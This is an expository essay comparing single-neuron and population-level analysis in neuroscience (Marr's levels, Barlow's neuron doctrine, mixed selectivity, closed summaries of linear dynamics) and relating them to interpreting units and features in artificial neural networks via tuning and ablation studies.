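# Single neurons or populations: what neuroscience's choice of level tells us about interpreting artificial networks

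## One network described at several levels

A brain and an artificial neural network both consist of many simple elements that pass signals to one another, and a scientist can describe either at several levels. A low-level description lists what each element does and how strongly it drives the others. A higher-level description covers only the joint activity of thousands of elements, or only what the whole system achieves, such as recognising a face or moving an arm. For decades neuroscientists explained brains mainly through single cells. In *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022) describe a paradigm shift since then towards work that combines models of single neurons with analysis of whole populations.

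People who study artificial networks face the same choice, but they can read and change every connection and activation in a trained network. Mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions, relies on that access. Its central question is whether analysing the parts of a network, given full access to them, can explain what the whole does. This is an old question in neuroscience. Neuroscientists have asked versions of it about a microprocessor, a small circuit in the crab's stomach and the motor cortex of monkeys, and each case has a near counterpart in artificial networks.

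### Cells, units and what researchers measure

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical input from other neurons. Its voltage rises and falls with that input, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell emits a spike, a brief pulse that travels to other cells. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* (Fehrman and Meliza, 2025) simulates this with a simple rule. At each time step, the voltage keeps a fraction of its old value and adds the weighted input from outside the cell's layer and the weighted spikes from within the layer. If the voltage has reached the threshold, the cell spikes and the voltage returns to zero. Real neurons are much more complicated. For most purposes, experimenters count spikes in short bins, 10 milliseconds long for instance, or smooth them over time, and work with the resulting firing rate instead of individual spikes.

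A unit is one element of an artificial network, the counterpart of a neuron. Units usually sit in layers. Each one multiplies the activities in the layer before it by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function, typically one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activity, a single number that resembles a firing rate more than a spike. Training adjusts the weights. Some papers use "unit" more broadly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), for example, applies it to any single number that depends on the network's input, including a weighted mixture of many elements.

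Two measurements are common at this level, tuning and ablation. Tuning is how a cell's or unit's average response varies with a stimulus or task variable; some cells in visual cortex, for example, fire most for an edge at one particular angle. Ablation is removing or silencing a component to see what changes; in a brain, this is called a lesion. Tuning describes what a unit responds to, while ablation tests how it affects the rest of the system. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero could be clearly tuned but have no effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes this difference with the older neuroscience terms receptive field (how a unit transforms its input) and projective field (how it influences later processing). It observes that most interpretability methods look only at activations, which reflect the receptive field.

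### The population state

Suppose an experimenter records 100 neurons at once. At any moment the recording is a list of 100 firing rates, which we can treat as a point in a space with 100 dimensions. This point is the population state, and it traces a path over time.

Neurons in a circuit drive one another, so their activities are correlated, and the points tend to fill only a small part of the space. Dimensionality reduction uses this to replace the long list with a short one. Principal component analysis, the standard example, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. If two neurons always rise and fall together, their points lie close to a diagonal line, and a single number, the position along the line, describes their activity nearly as well as two. A number of this kind, inferred from the joint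 activity of many cells or units, is a latent variable.

The method ranks directions by variance. In cortex, a neuron's spike count varies more when its average count is higher, so a few very active cells can skew the result, as Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues warn. Variance also doesn't measure importance. Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, point out that one brain area may send signals to another along directions of low variance, which the method would rank near the bottom.

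A neural manifold is the low-dimensional surface or subspace near which population states lie. Mathematicians reserve "manifold" for a space that looks flat up close, while neuroscientists use it loosely for almost any low-dimensional structure in their data. Researchers also disagree about what such a structure is. On the view Fehrman and Meliza call descriptive, the latent variables are a convenient summary of the activity of the cells, which do all the computing. On the generative view, the latent variables have their own dynamics, simpler than those of the cells, and the recorded activity is a function of the latent variables plus noise. Both views can fit the same recording.

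### Marr's levels

This literature also uses "level" in another sense, which comes from David Marr, who worked on vision at MIT. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr complained that neurophysiologists had learned much about the individual neuron and "deceivingly little about the meaning of the circuits they compose". He argued that we describe heat at its own level, not by writing a wave equation for every particle, and then try to show that the two descriptions are consistent.

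The version of Marr's scheme that took hold has three levels, and *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* gives a compact modern statement of it. The computational level describes what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations it uses and the steps that transform them, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. (The 1976 working paper had four levels, because it separated basic components such as transistors from mechanisms such as adders and memories.) Marr's example was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. The theory of the transform is the same however it is calculated. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers would choose the fast Fourier transform algorithm, while one with a laser and photographic plates would choose an optical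 method.

Marr thought these levels were "only loosely related" and considered the top one the most important and the most neglected. Tomaso Poggio, who developed the framework with him, later put more emphasis on the connections between levels. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), he recalls that an earlier version, from his work with Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system, required studying all levels at the same time, because what one learns at higher levels helps in choosing experiments at lower ones. That point almost disappeared from the famous version, and Poggio wanted to restore it.

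Marr's levels do not distinguish single neurons from populations. The firing rate of one neuron and the state of a thousand are both measurements of the hardware, at a finer or coarser grain, and either might reveal something about an algorithm. *Levels of biological plausibility* reports widespread confusion over what a level is and discusses whether single-cell recordings and brain scans count as different levels.

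Marr's levels are harder to apply to artificial networks than they look. It is true but uninformative to say that a trained network's internal vectors are its representations and that the forward pass, the arithmetic from input to output, is its algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls such applications of the levels trivial because they leave out what the vectors represent and what procedure the arithmetic carries out. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), much interpretability work so far belongs at the implementation level.

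### When a summary predicts its own future

A small linear model makes it possible to say exactly when a higher-level description can stand on its own. Let x(t) be the population state at time t, and let it change by the rule

x(t+1) = A x(t).

A is a table of weights, where the entry in row i and column j is how strongly unit j drives unit i. Shenoy and Kao use this equation, with an extra term B u(t) for input from elsewhere, as the simplest model of neural population dynamics. Without the extra term, the dynamics are autonomous, meaning that the system's change depends only on its present state.

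Now take a summary z(t) = C x(t), where C combines the activities into fewer numbers. The summary is a closed description if its present value, with known inputs, suffices to predict its future values. One step later it equals C A x(t), and this depends on z alone exactly when some matrix F satisfies

CA = FC,

since then z(t+1) = F C x(t) = F z(t). Put differently, it makes no difference whether one lets the network run and then summarises, or summarises first and runs the summary forward. Known inputs do no harm, as they only add a term C B u(t). Mathematicians and chemists know the operation as lumping. Horstmeyer and Atay (2016), in *Characterization of Exact Lumpability for Vector Fields on Smooth Manifolds*, trace it to work on Markov chains (random processes whose next state depends only on the current one) and to a 1969 study by Kuo and Wei, who stated the condition for systems of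 chemical reactions.

Suppose a network has two units and multiplies its state by A = [[0.5, 0.3], [0.2, 0.6]] (first row first) at each step. Let z be the sum of the two activities. From the state (1, 0) the network goes to (0.5, 0.2), so z falls from 1 to 0.7. From (0, 1) it goes to (0.3, 0.6), so z falls from 1 to 0.9. The sum is therefore not closed, because its current value does not determine its next one.

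If instead A = [[0.5, 0.3], [0.3, 0.5]], each column adds up to 0.8, so each unit passes on a total of 0.8 of its activity. However the activity is initially divided between the units, the sum is multiplied by 0.8 at every step, so it is closed, with F = 0.8.

The first network does have a closed description, but it uses the weighted sum 2x₁ + 3x₂ instead of the plain sum. This weighted sum also shrinks by exactly 0.8 per step. *Proper Lumping for Positive Bilinear Control Systems* (Jiménez-Pastor, Toller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three variables in which x₁ + 2x₂ and x₃ together form a closed pair, while replacing x₁ + 2x₂ with x₁ + x₂ would break the closure.

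The restriction to present values in the definition also does some work. In the first network two successive readings of the sum reveal both activities, because a 1 followed by 0.7 can only have come from (1, 0). A summary that remembers its own past can smuggle the parts back in. Definitions for noisy systems often permit this. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, calls a summary closed when

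I(past of x; future of z) − I(past of z; future of z) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells about another. The full history of the parts then adds nothing to what the summary's own history already gives. In that respect the condition is more lenient than CA = FC.

Different weights can produce the same closed summary. The columns of A = [[0.1, 0.7], [0.7, 0.1]] also add up to 0.8, so the sum is again multiplied by 0.8 at each step. But from (1, 0) the earlier network moves to (0.5, 0.3), while this one moves to (0.1, 0.7), with most of the activity now in the other unit. This is an example of degeneracy, in which systems with different components or parameters produce the same output. Experimenters have found it in the crab's stomach circuit. Philosophers have a related thesis, multiple realizability, which holds that different lower-level kinds can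 realize the same higher-level kind.

If we cut the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 in both closed networks, by setting the lower-left weight to zero, and start each from (1, 0), the sum drops to 0.5 in the first and to 0.1 in the second. We could not have told the networks apart from z before the cut. The cut also leaves the sum no longer closed, because the columns of the weight matrix no longer add up to the same value.

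Disturbing the activity has a much milder effect. Adding 1 to unit 1 raises the sum by 1 in both networks, and the sum then keeps shrinking by a factor of 0.8. Shenoy and Kao make the same distinction for brain experiments, between disturbing the state x, for instance by electrical stimulation, and altering the dynamics A, by drugs, cooling or a lesion. A closed summary still holds after the first kind of interference, but there is no general reason to expect it to hold after the second.

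### Three claims that run together

"It's all in the neurons" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that the lower level determines the higher, as the two activities determine the sum in all the networks above. Rosas notes that any summary computed from the parts can change only if the parts do, though the parts can change without changing the summary. Philosophers call this asymmetry supervenience. The claim is weak because it is true of every such summary, even the sum whose current value did not predict its next value.

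Whether a researcher can find the higher level by studying the lower is a question about methods, and the answer may differ from one system to the next. For linear models, Jiménez-Pastor and colleagues rely on an algorithm that takes the weights and an output to preserve and finds the smallest closed summary. The computation required grows only polynomially with the size of the system. They also tried their own, more restricted kind of lumping on over 1,000 models of dynamics on networks and could reduce at least half of them. To use the algorithm, though, a researcher has to choose which output to preserve, and may not know which one matters in an unfamiliar network. Brains and trained networks are also far from linear.

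Outside the linear case the evidence is less encouraging. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, take the opacity of deep learning models as a sign that even a full description of the parts and their interactions may not show where higher-level phenomena arise. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) adds two examples. Neuroscience's methods did not recover the functional blocks of a microprocessor, and biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 but still cannot fully explain how it turns sensation into behaviour. The worm is the weaker example, since a wiring diagram leaves out how the cells' activity changes over time and so falls well short of full access. A subtler danger is that a researcher stops once a method finds something at its own level. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends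 treating the choice of level as a hypothesis and testing it against evidence from adjacent levels.

The last meaning is usually that no higher-level description could do without the neurons. Closure makes the opposite claim precise, that the higher level can be predicted without the lower one. Rosas and colleagues compare it to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends only on a and b, not on any detail of the transistors. This can hold before anyone has studied the parts. Thermodynamics, as Marr remarks, came before descriptions in terms of elementary components. Closure can also fail when the parts are understood. A researcher may understand every weight in the first two-unit network and still need both units' activities to predict what the sum of those activities will do next.

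The Hopfield network is a less trivial example of a network with a closed summary. It is a model of memory in which every unit connects to every other and the weights make certain stored patterns stable. When started from a scrambled pattern, it settles into one of the stored ones. Rosas shows that the overlaps between the current state and each stored pattern form a closed summary, so which pattern the network retrieves depends only on the starting overlaps. He derives this from symmetry, since the dynamics stay the same under any permutation of the units that leaves the overlaps unchanged. He then trained networks of 20 × 20 units on the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections. Summaries derived from the symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later substantially better than arbitrary groupings of the same size did.

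In that model, a formula sets the weights from the stored patterns, so the right summary follows from the formula. Experimenters recording from motor cortex have no such formula. They usually take the directions of greatest variance and hope that activity along them also predicts its own future, which principal component analysis does not guarantee.

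## Selective cells in visual and prefrontal cortex

For most of the twentieth century, experimenters recorded one or a few cells at a time, so they could not look for directions of variance in a population. Many also thought the single cell was the right level to study. This view is called the neuron doctrine, a name that covers two claims.

The anatomical claim goes back to the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who argued from the late 1880s that the nervous system consists of separate cells rather than one continuous web of fibres. Electron microscopes later showed the gaps between cells, and nobody seriously disputes the claim now. The functional claim is that single neurons are also the units of function in the nervous system. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, tie this claim to the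 receptive field, which Rafael Yuste describes as the feature of the sensory world that activates a neuron and "defines its function". If every cell has such a feature, a researcher can learn what a cell is for by finding the stimulus that activates it most strongly. But neurons could be separate cells without each having such a feature, just as a picture on a screen consists of separate pixels that don't individually stand for anything in it.

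### Barlow's dogmas

Horace Barlow, a British vision researcher, gave the functional claim its best-known form in a 1972 paper, *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?* It rests on five statements that he called dogmas, and also called speculative. The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints them. In short:

- To understand nervous function, one should study interactions between cells, and nothing larger or smaller.
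- The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as it can.
- Each sensory neuron has a trigger feature, and experience and development match these features to patterns that recur in the input.
- A percept corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of very many, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
- The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

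Barlow gave two reasons why a few active cells should be enough. First, he argued that single neurons are reliable, pointing to recordings in which single cells responded dependably to very weak stimuli. Physiologists had tended to regard single neurons as noisy and useful only when averaged, but Barlow blamed much of the apparent noise on experimenters who did not know what drove the cell. Second, a cell that responds to a whole recurring pattern can replace many cells that each respond to a point, because neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness and edges usually continue. As an early example of cells that respond to patterns, Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled Jerome Lettvin's claim of 1959 that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each responded to a different pattern in space and time, and admitted that he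 hadn't believed much of it at first.

Barlow's comparison of cells to words separates his view from the "grandmother cell", Lettvin's joke about a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. Cells can combine as words do, and if any three of 1,000 cells may be active at once, about 166 million combinations are possible. On this view, a percept is still a pattern across cells, but a very sparse one in which each active cell has its own meaning.

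Barlow's longer wording of the opening dogma makes a stronger claim, that a description of how one nerve cell's activity influences other cells, and how it responds to their influence, is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". Marr agreed in part, since nothing else in the brain observes what the cells do, but he objected that such a description leaves out the computational level.

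### Edges and faces

The best evidence for the functional doctrine came from vision. Stephen Kuffler had found that certain cells in the cat's retina have receptive fields made up of a small centre and a ring around it. Light on the centre excites an on-centre cell and light on the ring inhibits it, while an off-centre cell does the reverse. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel took Kuffler's approach into the cat's visual cortex, a plan that Hubel's 1981 Nobel lecture traces to a meeting in a cafeteria. Spots of light had little effect on the cortical cells, but one cell fired vigorously as they pushed a glass slide into the projector. It was responding to the faint moving shadow of the slide's edge, at one particular angle.

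In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel proposed how such tuning might arise. If several cells with on-centres in a row all feed one cortical cell, a bar of light along the row excites all of them, while a bar across it excites only one or two. This would produce what they called a simple cell, tuned to an edge or bar at one angle and position. If several simple cells with the same preferred angle and neighbouring positions feed another cell, that cell (a complex cell) responds to the angle wherever the bar falls within a larger area. Here studying the parts did recover some of the function, because the tuning at each stage followed from the tuning at the stage before. This idea of stages later shaped artificial vision networks, whose units often show similar selectivity.

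Cells further along the visual pathway prefer more complex stimuli. In 1972 Charles Gross and colleagues described cells in monkey temporal cortex that responded to elaborate shapes, including one that responded to the outline of a monkey's hand. Gross's group and others then found cells that preferred faces. Brain imaging later showed that many of these face cells are clustered in small regions called face patches.

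A cell's preference for faces does not show that perception depends on it, so experimenters also stimulated or silenced face-selective sites. Arash Afraz and colleagues (2006) had monkeys sort noisy pictures into faces and other things. When they passed a weak current through sites whose cells preferred faces, the monkeys answered "face" more often, and the effect was larger at more selective sites. Srivatsun Sadagopan and colleagues (2017) silenced one face patch with a drug, and the monkeys became worse at finding faces in natural scenes but not at finding bodies or objects. Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2012) stimulated face-selective cortex in a man who already had electrodes in his brain for medical reasons, and the man reported that the face of the person in front of him had turned into someone else's.

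These experiments establish that face-selective cortex contributes to seeing faces. They are weaker evidence for Barlow's doctrine, because a current or a drug reaches many cells, and none of these studies showed that a handful would be enough. The specialisation is also imperfect. Sebastian Moeller and colleagues (2017) found that stimulating face patches distorted how monkeys saw some roughly face-shaped objects, such as apples, as well as faces. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* adds that knowing a region is causally involved does not show what it computes.

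Recordings from monkeys suggest that a single face cell carries far too little information to identify a face. In one set of recordings, a face cell carried on average 0.4 bits of information about which of 20 faces the animal was seeing. Picking out one face in 20 takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so it would take 11 such cells even if their information didn't overlap. Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017) described each face as a point in a space with many dimensions, and found that a face cell's firing rate follows the face's position along one axis of that space. Many faces share a position on any one axis, so one cell's response can't identify a face, but Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the faces the monkeys saw from the responses of about 200 cells. Each cell can still be interpreted on its own, but it represents a coordinate, whereas Barlow had expected something more like a word.

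### Prefrontal cells that mix variables

Cells in prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fit the doctrine much less well. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal cells from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order. In some blocks of trials, it then watched a second sequence and indicated whether it matched the first (recognition). In others, it picked out the two objects in order from an array of three (recall). The twelve possible sequences and two kinds of test make 24 conditions.

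Few of the cells had a neat trigger feature. A typical cell might respond to one object, but only when it came first, and more in recall blocks than in recognition blocks. Tuning of this kind, to a combination of several variables, is mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues could nevertheless decode every aspect of the task from the population. They then altered the data to eliminate the cells' individual selectivity for one aspect at a time, and could still decode that aspect. (*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes the selective neurons as excluded, which is a different operation.)

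Two imaginary cells show how this can happen. Cell 1 fires for object A in recognition blocks and object B in recall blocks, and cell 2 fires in all recall blocks. On average, neither cell responds more to A than to B, but their combined activity identifies the object. If cell 2 is silent, the block is recognition, so activity in cell 1 means A. If cell 2 is active, activity in cell 1 means B. An experimenter who tested only each cell's average response to the objects would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the cells carry no information about them.

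A decoder of this kind has to interpret one cell's activity using the other's. A linear readout is simpler. It adds up the cells' activities with fixed weights and responds if the total passes a threshold. One neuron receiving input from many others can do roughly this, so it matters what a linear readout can extract. The standard hard case is exclusive-or, the rule "one or the other but not both". Suppose the monkey must press a lever for object A in recognition blocks and for object B in recall blocks, and otherwise do nothing. Let r₁ be 1 for object A, r₂ be 1 in recall blocks, and r₃ be 1 only for object A in recall blocks.

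| Condition | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Press? | r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| A, recognition | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| B, recall | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| A, recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |

No weights on the purely tuned cells r₁ and r₂ alone can solve the problem. Each cell is active in exactly one "yes" row and one "no" row, so the weighted totals for the two "yes" rows add up to the same number as those for the two "no" rows. A correct readout would need both "yes" totals above the threshold and both "no" totals at or below it, which would make the "yes" sum larger. A cell that simply summed the two variables wouldn't help, because the sums would still be equal. The non-linear cell r₃ breaks the equality, and weights of 1, 1 and −2 on r₁, r₂ and r₃ then solve the problem with a threshold of one half.

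In the space of population states, r₁ and r₂ place the four conditions at the corners of a flat square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Adding r₃ lifts one corner out of the plane. There are 16 ways to sort four conditions into "yes" and "no". A linear readout can perform 14 of them with r₁ and r₂, and all 16 once r₃ is added. Rigotti and colleagues measured the dimensionality of the recorded activity from the number of ways a linear readout could sort their 24 conditions. Dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly and collapsed when they made errors. The identity of the objects could still be decoded on error trials, so the monkeys apparently still had the information, but in a form that allowed fewer linear readouts.

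That result is a correlation. A lapse of attention could cause both the error and the loss of dimensionality, and Rigotti and colleagues did not manipulate dimensionality to see whether errors followed. An experiment on mice comes closer to a causal test of the exclusive-or case. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), mice had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to decide whether to turn left or right. Silencing a network of visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas made them less accurate, especially while they had to combine the two cues. Some cells in that network responded to a single type of trial, as r₃ does, and a relatively small number of them represented the correct direction accurately. But because the silencing affected whole areas, it doesn't isolate the contribution of the mixed cells.

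A cell like r₃ is also about as selective as a cell can be, because it fires in only one of four conditions. Whether it counts as a trigger-feature cell or a mixed one depends partly on how the experimenter divides up the task. Vaccari and colleagues similarly point out that a cell that looks purely selective in one experiment may be a mixed cell that nobody has tested with enough variables. They add that "variable" has no agreed definition. A cell tuned to a position responds to a mixture of two coordinates, but most people would call it selective.

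Mixing isn't equally common everywhere. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, found non-linear mixing in more cells of prefrontal than of parietal cortex during a working memory task. Vaccari and colleagues report that in a person with paralysis, different groups of parietal cells represented different body parts, with other variables mixed at random within each group. Mixing also doesn't by itself show that the brain needs flexible readouts. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) argues that mixed codes also protect information against noise, and so predicts them even where no linear readout would use them. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* (2024) compares two of the accounts still under consideration: that cells carry arbitrary, diverse mixtures, and that they encode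 useful intermediate quantities, such as the expected value of an action.

### The population doctrine

Cells like these, together with electrodes that could record many cells at once, encouraged a new doctrine centred on populations of neurons. The idea was older, since researchers studying motor cortex had been combining the responses of broadly tuned cells since the 1980s. In 2015 Yuste argued that groups of neurons, which he called ensembles or networks, may be the functional units of the brain. In 2019 Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham proposed the term "neural population doctrine" and argued that in many brain regions the population is the essential unit of computation. In 2021 Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden applied the doctrine to cognition, organising it around five ideas: state spaces, manifolds, coding dimensions (directions in the space that correspond to a variable), subspaces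 and dynamics. In the same year, David Barack and John Krakauer described the wider dispute as one between two views of cognition.

*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a thesis, notes that Yuste's proposal and Saxena and Cunningham's both emphasize interactions between neurons, without which there would be little reason to study a group. But Barlow's first dogma was also about interactions between cells. The disagreement is over whether describing each cell and its connections is enough to understand function, or whether that requires quantities defined only for the group, such as the dimensionality that collapsed in Rigotti's error trials.

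The new doctrine also depends on single cells more than its name suggests. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review, classes mixed selectivity as a property of individual neurons, but treats trajectories, subspaces and manifolds as properties of the population. Rigotti's result concerns what a readout could extract from the population at a given moment, not whether the population's current state predicts its future states. Of Ebitz and Hayden's five ideas, only dynamics addresses that second question, so a researcher can accept most of the doctrine without having a closed description at any level.

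### A defence of the single cell

Advocates of population-level analysis have a good reason to distrust tuning. Rotating a cloud of population states may change the tuning of every cell, but a linear readout gives the same output if its weights are rotated to match. The same computation therefore seems compatible with almost any tuning. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) reply in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that biology limits which rotations a brain can use, because firing rates can't fall below zero and spikes use energy. They argue that such constraints can align a cell's tuning with the algorithm closely enough for the tuning to reveal the algorithm.

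Their simplest case has two cells and two variables, which we can take to vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. If each cell follows one variable, it needs a baseline rate of 1 to keep its rate from going negative. If we measure energy use by the mean squared rate, each cell uses 1/3 for the variation and 1 for the baseline, so the pair uses 8/3. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that each cell follows a mixture of the variables, the mixtures range between −√2 and √2. The baseline must rise to √2, and the pair uses 14/3, which is 75% more than with one variable per cell. This saving depends on the square shape of the data. If the values fill a disc instead, every rotation has the same range and uses the same energy. Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that the separation appears only when the inputs are sufficiently "square".

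Whittington and Dorrell's main example is a twisted exclusive-or, which comes from *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025). An artificial network receives three numbers, x, y and z. The first two are each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. The third is Δ times the correct answer, so the network could ignore x and y and read the answer from z, but when Δ is small this takes large weights. Two units, one for positive z and one for negative z, solve the task this way. The network can instead solve it as an exclusive-or with four units, each tuned to one of the four combinations of x and y. Whittington and Dorrell compare the solutions by the sum of their squared weights, which is 4/Δ for the best two-unit solution and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the four-unit one. At Δ = 0.5 these sums are 8 and about 5.3, and at Δ = 1 they are 4 and about 4.6. The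 four-unit solution has the smaller sum when Δ is below √(2/3), or about 0.82, and the two-unit solution has the smaller sum above that. A researcher who looked at the tuning of the units would see immediately which algorithm the network used.

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that one needs to look at single units. The four inputs produce two distinct population states in the two-unit solution and four in the four-unit solution. No rotation changes these counts, so someone could also tell the algorithms apart from the population states alone, without tuning curves. Whittington and Dorrell don't claim that single neurons are the only way to identify an algorithm, but they ask why one wouldn't use the constraints single neurons provide. The algorithms are also easy to tell apart here because there are only two candidates, both known in advance.

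The example also does not show that an energy penalty determines the algorithm. Jarvis and colleagues had already found the same crossover at √(2/3) by a different argument, in which the network adopts the solution that gradient descent learns faster. Their account has no penalty on large weights, and their simulated networks of 128 hidden units adopted whichever solution was learned faster. The lower-energy solution in this example is also the one learned faster, so the example cannot separate the two explanations.

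The next task in the paper by Jarvis and colleagues is a harder test for the defence. A network had to produce an object's properties, some of which held in every context and others in only one context out of three. Jarvis and colleagues found no units in the trained network that were dedicated to a single context. One group of units was active in every context, and three other groups were each active in two contexts out of three. Each of these groups also drove the properties belonging to all three contexts, including wrong ones, and the other groups cancelled the errors. The network used this arrangement because it allowed faster learning than giving each context its own units. With four or five contexts, each context-dependent group was active in all contexts but one, so the mixing increased.

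A researcher who studied one of these units alone could describe its tuning accurately ("active in contexts 1 and 2") but would be misled about its job, because part of its output exists only for other units to cancel. The tuning is still useful, since Jarvis and colleagues could recover the groups with a simple clustering method. They put no penalty on the weights in this task, so the result doesn't refute the claim about energy use. It does show that a network can learn an orderly algorithm whose steps are visible only when one looks at several groups of units together.

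The best biological case in Whittington and Dorrell's defence is grid cells and place cells, which are active as a rat moves around. A grid cell fires at regularly spaced locations and a place cell typically at one, but principal component analysis of the two populations gives similar results. Knowing how individual cells fire led researchers to different models of what each type does. Whittington and Dorrell concede that this comparison is slightly a straw man, since other population analyses would separate the two. They also call their overall thesis "a long way from substantiated", particularly for vision, where researchers often don't know the algorithm or even the task.

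## Single units and learned features in artificial networks

Research on artificial networks has moved between the same levels as neuroscience, but in much less time. Until about 2020, much of the work on image networks examined single units. Since 2023, many researchers have preferred features that a second network extracts from the activity of many units. The experiments on single units used networks that are small by present standards, but they raised a question that applies equally to learned features: whether a component that looks meaningful also matters to what the network does.

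### Units that match a concept

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Each unit is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image, so its activity forms a map. The researchers marked the places where each unit's activity was in its top 1%. A separate program had labelled regions of the images with 1,825 concepts, and the researchers labelled each unit with the concept whose regions best overlapped the marked places.

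Bau and colleagues found units matching 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours among the 512 units in a network's last convolutional layer. The network had been trained only on scene labels such as "hangar" and "runway", yet one unit responded to aeroplanes. A simple threshold on that unit's activity distinguished aeroplanes from other things in a different photograph collection with 85.6% accuracy (chance is 50%). However, the matches are loose. The regions where the aeroplane unit was active and the regions showing aeroplanes overlapped by only 9% of their combined area, and the study counted any overlap of 4% or more as a match.

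These units resemble Barlow's cells with trigger features. As with face cells, a good match doesn't show that the network uses the unit.

### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. They used three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer one for small photographs of ten kinds of thing (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer one for a much larger collection (ImageNet). For each unit they found the class of image that excited it most and calculated

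selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activity for that class and μ_rest its mean activity for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A unit active for one class only scores 1. They then ablated each unit by fixing its activity at zero, and recorded how much the network's error on new images grew.

Selectivity was a poor predictor of importance. On the digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative relation came from the early layers, and there was no relation in later layers. On ImageNet, there was no sign that selective units mattered more. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may mislead, and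 compared their result with Rigotti's prefrontal recordings.

The index gives a low score to units that carry a little information about every class, a limitation they acknowledged. They repeated the analysis with mutual information, which does count that information, and got similar results. They tested selectivity for classes, though, not for features such as fur or wheels, so the result doesn't directly concern units like the aeroplane detector.

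The other limitation is that they measured the network's overall error. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from a scene classifier. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. The average over 365 classes barely reflects these losses, because a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less to overall accuracy, but also found that the more selective a unit was, the more its removal hurt the class it affected most.

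Bau and colleagues also removed groups of units. They ranked the 512 units by how much each contributed to recognising ski resorts, and the top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. They measured accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
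| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| all but those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes followed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

The units in that experiment were ranked by their effects, and their labels were checked afterwards. Bau and colleagues also did the reverse. In a network that generates pictures of churches, they picked the 20 units whose activity best matched trees and switched them off. Over 10,000 images, the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed as they were, with plausible walls and windows where the trees had stood. Switching on 20 "door" units added a door that suited the building in size and style, but almost never added one in the sky or on a tree. The labels therefore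 predicted what the units did, but only within limits, since nearly half the tree area remained and whether the door units produced a door depended on the activity around them.

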